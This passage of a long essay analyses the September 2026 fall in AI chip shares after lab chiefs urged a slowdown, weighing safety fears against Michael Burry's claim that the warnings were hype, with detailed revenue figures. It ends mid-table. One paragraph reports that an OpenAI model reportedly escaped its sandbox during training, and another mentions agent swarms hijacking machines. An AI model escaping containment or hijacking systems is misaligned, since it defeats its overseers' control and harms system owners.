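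One objection to the first premise is that the danger was already public, because Coxon and Hubinger had spoken out days before Amodei's essay. 凤凰网 described the two men's posts as the climax of the debate that preceded the selling, but reported no fall in shares that week.

Any reaction in the wider market was small. Reuters reported that after Monday's losses, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were each only about 2% below their record highs. They must have been about 1.5% below them on Friday, so they had lost at most that much since Coxon resigned. Chip shares could have slipped further without attracting comment, but no day the week before was as bad as Monday, when the semiconductor index had its largest fall since 1 July.

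This timing fits fear of a slowdown better than fear of extinction. Hubinger gave investors a frightening number on Wednesday, but they didn't sell heavily until after the weekend, by which time Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed going slower. Investors probably pay more attention to chief executives than to researchers, but the chief executives also gave them new information about what the laboratories might do. Coxon had said that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Over the weekend, three competitors said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. Altman also told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI capabilities much further.

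### Whether a slowdown had become more likely

Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, doubted that the slowdown was real without a moratorium on training. He told Roytburg that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow down. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead, so companies risk little by voicing support for a slowdown until the others are bound as well.

Chuck Carlson, chief executive of Horizon Investment Services, took a similar view. He told Reuters he needed "to see something concrete", such as cancelled orders or construction deals, before he would treat the slowdown as more than talk. He also pointed out that once OpenAI and Anthropic had sold shares to the public, their shareholders would demand growth. That would make it harder for either company to slow down, whatever its chief executive had promised.

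Trump's opposition was another reason for doubt, because parts of Amodei's plan, such as the antitrust waiver, needed the government's help. His opposition made a government-imposed slowdown less likely in the near term and a coordinated one legally riskier, but it didn't prevent a laboratory from slowing down on its own.

These objections show that a slowdown was far from certain, but the safety reading only requires that investors thought one somewhat more likely than they had on Friday. Three chief executives who had been competing to build the most capable models had just said they wanted to go slower, and that probably changed some investors' estimates. Some investors worried more about government regulation than about the laboratories slowing down. Erik Kratz, chief investment officer at Arena Private Wealth, told Reuters that "regulatory overreaction" was a more serious risk than an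 actual slowdown in development.

### From slower progress to fewer chip orders

The third premise is the most doubtful. Amodei's plan did not call for cutting computing power, and a lab that pauses work on a stronger model can still need chips to serve its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing over several years, so even a sincere change of plan would take time to affect orders.

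Luria told Roytburg that hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand as long as AI keeps improving exponentially. If progress slows, he said, they can stop building, as Amazon did with its warehouses, and the capacity they already have could keep increasing their revenue and profits for some time.

Chipmakers could lose from a slowdown well short of a halt. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were expected to raise capital expenditure by about 36%, from about $795 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Bank of America figures cited by Reuters. No hyperscaler had cut spending, but if it stayed at its 2026 level, suppliers would receive some $285 billion less in 2027 than analysts had forecast. A share price that assumes rapid growth can fall a long way when the company's sales stop growing.

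Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought spending was in no danger. He wrote on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up. China was not slowing down either, and Roytburg noted that the Chinese laboratory Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, Nvidia would gain orders from these competitors even as it lost some from OpenAI and Anthropic.

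Ives's argument is strong against a slowdown by two companies but weaker against Amodei's proposal to include all the leading laboratories in democratic countries and try to bring in authoritarian governments later. Z.AI's $5 billion fundraising is also only about 0.6% of what the five American hyperscalers were expected to spend that year, so Chinese laboratories would need many such fundraisings to offset even a modest cut in American spending.

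Kratz made a different objection, telling Reuters that "the buildout doesn't stop because the CEOs asked for guardrails" and that a credible safety framework would make it easier to finance data centres, which take many years to pay for themselves. A serious accident could bring much harsher restrictions than Amodei had asked for, so modest limits now might protect chip orders later. This argument may well be right over five or ten years, but it gave traders little reason to hold Nvidia that Monday.

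### Who fell and who rose

The fourth premise can explain why hyperscalers gained on a day when their suppliers fell. In an invented example, a hyperscaler takes in $200 billion of cash from its business each year and spends $160 billion of it on data centres, which leaves $40 billion. If it cuts construction by a quarter, its suppliers lose $40 billion of sales and the hyperscaler keeps that money, doubling what it has left to $80 billion.

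Prices on 14 September mostly followed this pattern. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while all thirty companies in the semiconductor index fell. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) also described billions of dollars moving from chips towards software by Monday morning. Kratz told Reuters that investors were punishing the "picks-and-shovels layer" hardest because it was the most exposed to slower progress in AI capabilities. The phrase refers to merchants who sold tools to gold miners and earned money only while people kept digging.

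Other suppliers to data centres fell in early European trading, according to 凤凰网. The chipmaker Infineon lost more than 6% and the network supplier Nokia about 5%, and the electrical-equipment makers Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric also fell. In Seoul, SK Hynix closed down more than 6% and Samsung more than 4%. A cut in data-centre construction would directly hurt makers of transformers and switchgear, but it's hard to see why fear for humanity would lead investors to sell those companies in particular.

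Hyperscalers' shares fell slightly before they rose. 凤凰网 reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were all slightly down before the New York market opened. Investors seem to have sold anything connected with AI at first, and to have distinguished between companies that buy chips and those that sell them only once regular trading began.

Amazon and Oracle don't fit the pattern. Amazon's shares fell, although Luria had named it among the companies that could stop building and collect the cash. Oracle, which Reuters counts among the hyperscalers, was also down during the session, though its layoffs may have contributed. Both companies rent out computing power, so investors who doubted that AI laboratories could pay their bills would have had reason to sell both stocks. Those doubts could also explain why Meta, which mostly builds data centres for its own use, gained more than Microsoft.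 But Microsoft and Alphabet also rent out a great deal of computing power, and their shares rose, so doubts about the laboratories can't explain the whole pattern either.

The winners may also have gained for reasons other than saved cash. By Ives's argument, Meta would have time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft may have gained because it sells software. Other software companies that had suffered from fears of AI competition, such as Autodesk and Adobe, also rose, though they don't build data centres on nearly the same scale. All of these gains make sense if investors expected slower AI progress, but some would also make sense if investors had decided that AI was less impressive or less profitable than they had thought.

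The rise in cybersecurity shares is harder to explain without the warnings. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained far more than Microsoft or Meta. Anyone who believed even part of Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents attacking computer systems would expect companies to spend more on security, whereas weak AI revenue would give companies no reason to do so. The relief that lifted software shares may also have lifted cybersecurity shares, but cybersecurity shares rose about twice as much.

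These investors do appear to have taken the danger seriously, but as one that companies would pay to protect themselves against. They don't appear to have been pricing in human extinction, which would make CrowdStrike's shares as worthless as Nvidia's.

### How large a fall a slowdown could cause

If investors had previously given a slowdown no chance, the fall in a share's price is the new probability multiplied by the loss. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third, a 10% chance of one would lower the share price by 0.10 × 33.3%, or about 3.3%, which is close to the 3.4% drop at Nvidia's close.

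The match shows that a moderate change in investors' expectations was enough to cause Nvidia's fall. It doesn't show that investors had these numbers in mind, because a 20-percentage-point rise in the probability of a loss half as large would give the same result.

A third is also a high estimate of how much value Nvidia would lose in the kind of slowdown Amodei described, which would give the world an extra year or two. At a discount rate of 10%, a share would lose about 9% of its value if all future payouts arrived a year late, and 17% if they arrived two years late. If the loss were 17%, the probability of a slowdown would have to rise by 20 percentage points to produce Nvidia's fall. For Nvidia to lose a third of its value, its profits would have to arrive more than four years late, or it would have to lose some orders for good.

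The table shows how many percentage points the probability of a slowdown would have to rise to explain each company's closing loss. It assumes that nothing else affected the share price and that investors had previously ignored the risk.

| Company | Fall on 14 September | If a slowdown costs a third of its value | If it costs half | If it costs everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.4% | 10 points | 7 points | 3 points |
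| Micron | 5.3% | 16 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| Arm | 9.7% | 29 points | 19 points | 10 points |
| Corning | 13.7% | 41 points | 27 points | 14 points |

All four companies face the same chance of a slowdown, so the differences between their share price falls must come from how much each would lose in one. A 10-point rise in that chance could explain Nvidia's fall, and also Micron's if a slowdown would cut its value by about half. To explain Arm's fall, Arm would have to lose nearly all its value. The rise can't explain Corning's fall, because Corning would have to lose more than its entire value. Corning also sells glass for phones and televisions, which people would keep buying.

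Either investors raised their estimate of a slowdown by much more than 10 points, in which case Nvidia's shareholders thought it would do them little harm, or something else, perhaps high share prices, added to the optical suppliers' losses. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, and the semiconductor index was still up nearly 60% in 2026 after Monday's fall. James Humphries, managing partner at Mindset Wealth Management, told Reuters that shares in AI chips and infrastructure had "virtually zero margin of error" for a limit on the industry's speed. Investors with large gains may have taken the warnings as a reason to sell whatever had risen most, without working out what a slowdown would cost each company.

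## Burry's argument that the warnings were cover for slowing growth

Michael Burry is an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, as told in the film *The Big Short*. He closed his hedge fund, Scion Asset Management, in late 2025 and now publishes his views and some of his trades in a paid newsletter, Cassandra Unchained. By September 2026 he had been warning about AI shares for most of a year.

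### What Burry had already said about AI shares

One of his complaints was about accounting. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. Many technology companies assume six years for Nvidia's processors, but Burry thinks two or three is realistic. If a company buys $60 billion of chips, it records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years, or $20 billion a year over three. The longer assumption therefore adds $10 billion to reported profit in each of the first three years. Burry accused Meta and Oracle of overstating their profits in this way, according to *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025).

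Nvidia disagreed, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that its hardware lasts a long time, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that Burry compared Nvidia with Cisco, the network-equipment maker whose shares collapsed after the dot-com boom. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed to a 22% rise in the rent for H100 chips. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *撤退信号？* (2026) that CoreWeave had also just signed a contract until 2029 for A100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2020. The higher rent and the long contract count against Burry's estimate that chips last two or three years, though an old chip may earn much less than a new one. They also suggest that demand for computing was strong in the week of Coxon's resignation.

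Burry's other main complaint was about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia said it would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's money may therefore come back to it as sales. In August 2026 Burry wrote that a growing share of Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement" (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008*). He also thought special-purpose companies and off-balance-sheet loans were hiding how much the industry had borrowed, as they had before 2008. Oracle, one of the companies he criticised, planned to raise $40 billion in debt and equity in one year to help pay for $70 billion of capital expenditure.

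Burry also doubted the coming IPOs. In May he wrote that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could together raise as much money, adjusted for inflation, as roughly 300 internet, technology, media and telecoms companies raised in 2000, according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Compares OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX IPO Hype To Dot-Com Bubble*. In June, a month after a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, he said that neither Anthropic nor SpaceX was worth even $1 trillion, NDTV reported.

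### His positions in September

Burry bets against shares in two ways. He can borrow a share, sell it and hope to buy it back more cheaply, or he can buy a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. A put gains value when the share falls but can expire worthless if the share doesn't fall in time.

Newspapers have often exaggerated the size of Burry's bets. Scion's filing for September 2025 showed puts on about 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares, as Rim reported in *Michael Burry, of "Big Short" fame, discloses options bets*. Those shares were worth $912 million and $187 million, which explains the billion dollars in Roytburg's headline, but options normally cost far less than the shares they cover. Rim also noted that several crashes Burry had predicted since 2008 had been much less spectacular. Burry says in his newsletter that he never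 predicted most of those crashes and that reporters had misread his filings, but he adds, "Today however, I am telling."

Outsiders cannot check his full portfolio for 2026. Scion's last filing covered 30 September 2025, and since then he has published only the trades he chooses to disclose, according to INDmoney (2026). On 30 June 2026 he announced new short positions in Nvidia at $198.09, in a fund of semiconductor shares at $642.80, and in Caterpillar and Tesla, according to Electrek's *Big Short's Michael Burry discloses new Tesla (TSLA) position* (2026). On 21 August Nvidia traded at $214.87, so he was losing about 8% on that position.

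On Wednesday 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Burry told subscribers that he had reduced every position he held. He had closed his December 2026 puts on Nvidia and the software company Palantir because options lose value quickly as they approach expiry. His largest shorts were still Oracle, Palantir and the neocloud Nebius, followed by Nvidia and the semiconductor fund, and he kept puts expiring in 2027 on Palantir and on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. Baystreet.ca's *Why The Big Short's Bet Against AI Might Not Pan Out* listed the same three largest shorts on 15 September. Burry therefore stood to gain when AI shares fell, though probably by less than he would have a few weeks earlier.

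### The post of 13 September

On Sunday night, a day after Amodei, Altman and Musk had spoken, Burry wrote on X that it was "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers to talk of slowing down. Griffing (2026), in *'Big Short' Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, reproduced his four reasons:

1. Large language models "are not AI and won't be AGI", so there is no AI to slow down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.)
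2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown helps the companies that are already in front.
3. IPOs need hype, and "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype.
4. The talk is cover for "real uncontrollable slowing growth" at a time when IPOs look likely to be delayed.

Burry was explaining why the executives had spoken. He wrote before New York opened, so he can't have been explaining the selling there. But Tokyo opens on Sunday evening US time, so he may have seen SoftBank falling before he wrote. He gave no revenue figures to support his claim about growth.

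The argument that the warnings were hype fits Anthropic, which was still planning to list that autumn, since an executive who wants to sell shares soon has a reason to exaggerate what the product can do. OpenAI had put off its share sale, so the argument about cover fits it better, as an executive in that position may want a respectable excuse. Neither company clearly had both motives.

### From the warnings to the selling

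Commentators soon discussed Burry's post alongside the fall in share prices. After the market closed on Monday, Griffing reminded readers of Burry's view that AI shares were a bubble that could bring down the whole market "if investors panic" over heavy spending and limited revenue. Readers could easily have concluded that the fall was the start of that panic.

Other reports drew the connection differently. The summary of the German report *Nvidia-Short-Seller Burry* (2026) attributed the pressure on chip shares to the laboratory heads' call for a slowdown, which Burry thought was a pretext. On that account, investors had believed the call even though he told them not to. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Is Pushing Back on AI-Slowdown Calls* described his objections, then noted that AI-linked shares "sold off anyway". The word "anyway" makes sense only if Burry had given people a reason to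 hold AI shares. In part he had, because an investor who agreed that there was no AI to slow down would not fear a slowdown.

Burry's argument explains the selling only if investors had already seen through the warnings by Monday morning. This is awkward, because the warnings would then have failed to hide the slowing growth he says they were meant to cover.

A better version of the argument is that some investors may have taken the warnings themselves as a sign of slowing growth. They might have reasoned that a chief executive with booming sales would not ask for a slower pace, especially while delaying an IPO. In that case, the warnings would have started the selling by making investors doubt the growth, and the timing would look the same as if investors had sold over safety fears.

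Burry's argument could be right, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the four investors whom Reuters quoted after the fall said the laboratories were hiding poor sales. The argument also doesn't explain why cybersecurity shares rose.

### Others who doubted the growth or the warnings

Burry's claim that the warnings were cover for slowing growth combines two ideas that others held separately: that AI revenue was in trouble and that the warnings were not what they seemed.

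Ed Zitron, a technology writer and longtime critic of the AI industry, held the first view. He made his case in *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), published on 8 June, three months before the warnings. He has no money in the market, so he did not stand to profit if AI shares fell. His argument is mainly about the cost of building data centres. Developers were planning 190 gigawatts of capacity, and Huang had put the cost at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron reckoned the total at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, though the figures he cites multiply out to between $15 trillion and $19 trillion. He estimated that lenders were issuing barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year and would have to issue at least twice as much.

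According to Zitron, Anthropic had promised about $375 billion to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX for computing, and needed revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for it. He wrote that the industry needed $3 trillion or more by the end of 2030, and concluded that AI could not afford to slow down. This supports Burry's worry about growth but makes his account of the executives' motives harder to accept. A company with bills of that size and weakening sales would normally try to reassure its investors. It would gain from calling for restraint only if it had already given up on the growth it had promised and wanted something else to blame.

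Jim Chanos, a short seller best known for betting against the energy company Enron, raised a more limited concern in June 2025. He compared AI with the telecoms boom of 1999 and 2000, but thought AI companies had "a riskier revenue stream" because their customers can put projects on hold for six or nine months (Fortune, 2025). If customers did so, disappointing revenue would show up immediately, though he said, "We're not there yet." Chanos was speaking more than a year before the warnings and made no claim about anyone's motives. The drop in revenue he described could happen if customers became cautious at the same time, whether or not AI companies were trying to hide slowing growth.

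Griffing linked Trump with Burry because both dismissed the warnings. But Trump wanted the industry to keep building, while Burry thought it had already built too much.

### Whether there was any AI to slow down

Burry's statement that language models "are not AI" is mostly a dispute over words. For decades, computer scientists have used "artificial intelligence" for programs that play chess or recognise speech, and language models clearly qualify by that usage. Griffing took Burry to mean that the models have no independent thought and only predict text. Even if that were true, companies could still make the models more capable at a faster or slower pace, and Amodei wanted to limit that pace.

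AI models were so capable by December 2026 that it is hard to maintain there was nothing worth slowing down. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which people can solve every environment, the best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

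Burry's prediction that language models will never become AGI hasn't been settled. In November the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for staff on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). That same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of a minimal form of AGI arriving before 2028 at 65%. Even if Burry is right about AGI, he could be wrong about the slowdown, because the danger Amodei described in most detail, a swarm of agents hijacking machines across the internet, doesn't require AGI.

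### Who gains from a slowdown

A slowdown helps the leading laboratories if it also binds their competitors, and hurts them if it doesn't. Suppose a competitor is six months of progress behind the leader. If the leader works at half speed for a year while the competitor continues at full speed, the leader makes six months of progress, the competitor makes twelve, and they finish level. If both work at half speed, the competitor stays six months of progress behind but needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current position, doubling the leader's head start in time.

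Amodei's plan falls between these two cases because it would not bind Chinese laboratories at first. It would protect leading American laboratories from one another, but the Chinese companies that were catching up, such as Z.AI, could keep developing their models at full speed. Burry's argument is therefore weakest when applied to some of the competitors that OpenAI and Anthropic had most reason to fear.

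The laboratories might also save money if they all agreed to hold back. Each has to train larger models partly because the others do, so together they could spend less without any of them falling behind, although their existing computing contracts would keep the savings small at first.

The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. If the market thought a slowdown would secure OpenAI's lead, shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, should have risen. They fell, though the IPO delay probably explains part of the drop. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google's AI laboratory, rose, but the company also stood to save on capital expenditure.

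Burry was right that established companies can gain from restrictions on their industry. A large drug company, for instance, can afford long safety trials that a small competitor can't. The trials still keep dangerous drugs off the market, and rules on AI could likewise favour OpenAI and Anthropic while making the technology safer.

### Hype and the delayed IPOs

Burry wrote that IPOs "look to be pushed out", which was true of OpenAI but hardly of Anthropic. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported that by 1 October people expected Anthropic to list after the midterm elections in November. Anthropic did list then, less than ten weeks after Burry's post.

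| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | – | Has filed confidentially for an IPO |
| 12 September | Altman says it will probably wait until 2027, giving safety as one reason | Reportedly keeps to its plan for an autumn listing |
| 1 October | Reportedly looking to 2027 | Expected to list after the midterm elections |
| 19 November | Still private | Sells 980 million shares at $83 each |

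OpenAI's IPO delay is consistent with slowing growth. A company has to publish detailed accounts before an IPO, and one with disappointing sales may prefer to wait for a better year. Axios also reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was lower than the figure widely circulated in September. But a company with slowing growth may also have reason to hurry, since it can raise more money before investors notice. The delay is at most weak evidence of poor sales, and even strong evidence of poor sales would not prove that Altman invented his concern about safety.

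Anthropic is the better test of the claim about hype, because it sold shares after two months of public discussion about extinction. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the company raised about $81 billion and that its shares closed their first day up 17%, valuing it at roughly $1.75 trillion. By these figures, Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company. Burry had described this pattern in May, saying that companies put out "a small little bit" of their shares "to get a big pop", according to Stocktwits' *Will SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic Mega IPOs Break The Bull Market*.

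The warnings clearly didn't put buyers off, but it's much harder to show that they attracted any, because investors were also considering Anthropic's sales and products. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic acknowledged that its AI could pose an existential risk, and TechSpot counted 80 pages on risks. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted such a passage regardless of whether Amodei was sincere or the passage made the models sound impressive.

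A company's boast that its models are dangerous can also be true. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The announcement surely made both companies look impressive, but it also gave governments a reason to move quickly to safer encryption.

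### Whether the executives meant it

One reply to Burry is that Amodei was risking his own company's value, and people seldom risk so much for a pretext. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay to all payouts would cut Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by about 9%, or some $88 billion. But Anthropic would lose that value only if a slowdown happened and, as Luria argued, a company gives up little by endorsing one while it binds nobody.

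Actions that cost a company money are stronger evidence of sincere concern than statements are. According to a TechSpot article of 1 October, OpenAI had reportedly paused training of one of its latest models after the model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test software. A company that was only pretending to worry would have had little reason to interrupt training. The report is also relevant to whether the danger is real, because it describes something a model did.

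People with much less to gain had given similar warnings. Coxon may still have owned shares in his former employers, but accusing them of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise the price. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). These warnings are evidence about the danger, because they came from informed people who did not need an excuse for poor sales, but they are not much evidence about what Altman or Amodei believed. Hubinger's warning is less independent because he still worked for Anthropic.

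What the executives said before they had revenue to protect is better evidence of their sincerity. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023, he and Amodei both signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Burry's theory can't explain the 2015 post, and it explains the 2023 statement poorly because AI sales were growing fast from a small base at the time.

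These earlier statements don't explain the timing, however. Altman had feared AI for more than a decade and had spent most of that time building it as fast as he could, so fear alone had not made him ask for a slowdown. Something else must have changed by September 2026. Amodei cited faster progress and the attack by a swarm of agents, and Burry cited slower growth, though both could have happened.

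Burry's critics can argue that if self-interest is enough to discredit Amodei, it discredits Burry as well. He was short AI shares when he posted, he sells a newsletter about them, and at the end of September he wrote that markets should "tank hard" to stop the two IPOs. According to Tiarsmith's *Behold the Bull-Trap* (2026), in November he doubled his puts on the Nasdaq 100 and compared the October high to the market's peak in March 2000.

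Still, Burry probably didn't write the post to push prices down. He had just reduced his bets, he had been making similar criticisms of the industry since 2025, and much of the post would have reassured worried Nvidia shareholders. Only the claim about slowing growth gave anyone a new reason to sell. His positions also don't affect whether OpenAI's sales were slowing.

An executive can sincerely fear AI and also have a business reason to say so. While sales are doubling, slowing AI development would cost his company a lot of revenue, so he may keep his fear to himself or mention it only in general terms. Once growth weakens, a slowdown in development would cost less, and he finds it easier to ask for one. If this happened at OpenAI, Burry was right about why Altman spoke in September but wrong that the warning was insincere.

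## AI revenue: what was known in September and what came out later

Burry gave no figures when he claimed that AI revenue growth was slowing. Few outsiders could have checked the claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private and did not have to publish accounts. Outsiders learned about the companies' sales mostly from reporters who had obtained figures given to investors.

Most of those numbers were annualized revenue, also called run rate, which is recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in July has a run rate of $12 billion. When sales are rising fast, a company's run rate is far above its revenue in any actual year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was just under $4.6 billion, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), citing the company's prospectus.

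### What the public figures showed before the fall

The headline figures available on 14 September showed very fast growth. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects Anthropic's announcements, noted a run rate of more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. On 15 August, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) made the quarterly figure public, which was more than fourteen times that of the same quarter in 2025. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had beaten both of the forecasts it gave investors, which were $10.9 billion for the quarter and a run rate of just over $50 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially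 beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

OpenAI started the year with a run rate of $20 billion. By 14 August it was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the run rate had risen more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. In late August the research group Epoch AI found that the two companies' combined run rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. The combined rate had more than quadrupled in 2025 and was growing even faster in 2026.

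Investors could still have worked out that Anthropic's percentage growth was slowing. Its run rate grew roughly 45% a month between the end of December, when it was $9 billion, and early April, when it was $30 billion. It grew about 14% a month from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, if the May figure dates from the middle of the month. Anthropic added about $7 billion of run rate a month in both periods. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, so the slowdown need not have alarmed anyone, but investors who assumed 45% monthly growth would have overvalued the shares if the true figure was 14%.

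Customers also showed signs of becoming more careful. Ramp, whose software handles corporate spending, publishes data on what American businesses pay for AI. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a letter about July's data, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend". Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market, but in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens (short pieces of text, priced by the million) that businesses bought from Anthropic. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by just 0.23 percentage points in July, to 39.7%. Kharazian added that American companies were still increasing their AI spending overall.

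On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reported Ramp's next figures, which were worse. The top 1% of spenders, which supply about 80% of the two laboratories' revenue from businesses, had cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March. They were also switching to cheaper models, and the most advanced models' share of usage had fallen from 53% to 45% in about a month. Morgan Stanley had warned that as much as $300 billion of bonds that finance neoclouds could be in trouble if token prices did not keep up.

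Revenue can grow while prices fall if customers buy enough extra tokens. OpenAI's average price fell 38% between 1 August and early September, so it had to sell about 61% more tokens to keep the same revenue. Anthropic's fell 22%, which required about 28% more. OpenAI seems to have sold enough, because its run rate kept rising through September. Some of the price cuts were deliberate. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that GPT-5.6 Luna now cost a fifth of its launch price, and that the company's revenue from businesses had grown 32% from June to July. Roytburg thought this growth came from a larger market share, which would be good for OpenAI but would be weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

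Ramp's 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with its dollar figures. Its letter about July put median spending at $7,400 per employee among the top 1% of businesses, and Roytburg put the September figure at about $7,200, a drop of less than 3%. Ramp may have measured the two differently. Its data cover only American businesses, and spending per employee can fall while the number of customers rises. The safest reading is that the heaviest users stopped increasing their spending in late summer.

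### The $70 billion figure for OpenAI

The best-known AI revenue figure of that autumn came out after shares fell on 14 September. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's revenue run rate was nearing $70 billion, and the Financial Times reported on 8 October that it was actually about $50 billion. Neither report can have contributed to the fall.

The usual explanation for the gap is accounting. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods are legal, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure had been "grossed up" by adding partners' sales in full so that investors could compare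 it with Anthropic's.

The choice of method makes a modest difference for Anthropic. Its cloud partners keep about 16% of what customers pay through them, and such sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Leaving out the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, published on 3 September 2026, had already cited a source who put the reduction at 6% to 10%, so investors who followed the companies closely knew about the problem before the shares fell.

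Accounting can explain the whole $20 billion gap at OpenAI only if partners were selling at least $20 billion a year of its models that OpenAI didn't count as revenue. This is possible because, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models around April. But Dina also relayed a different account from The Information, in which the high figure was an estimate by one investor who had heard Friar say that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

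The numbers fit the second account well. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion, up 35% since the end of June, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. That means it must have started the quarter at about $30 billion, and 70% growth would bring it to about $50 billion. Mistakenly applying the 70% growth to the $40 billion figure would give $68 billion, which is the figure CNBC reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. This may be a coincidence, and CNBC's own source said the figure counted partners' revenue in full. Reports also conflict on whether OpenAI gave investors the $68 billion figure.

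OpenAI's run rate rose by about a quarter between mid-August and the end of September. On either account, the company had not lost $20 billion of sales, and the correction was bad news only for people who had believed the $70 billion figure during the nine days it stood.

### Quarterly growth at the two companies

On 14 October Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Its revenue had grown by about 141% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. If sales grow by the same percentage every month, each quarter's total is the previous quarter's total multiplied by the cube of the monthly growth factor. Since 1.34³ is about 2.41 and 1.13³ is about 1.45, Anthropic's growth fell from about 34% a month to about 13%.

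OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to the research firm Sacra. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a rise of nearly 50% in the third, to about $10 billion.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Monthly growth, first to second | Monthly growth, second to third |
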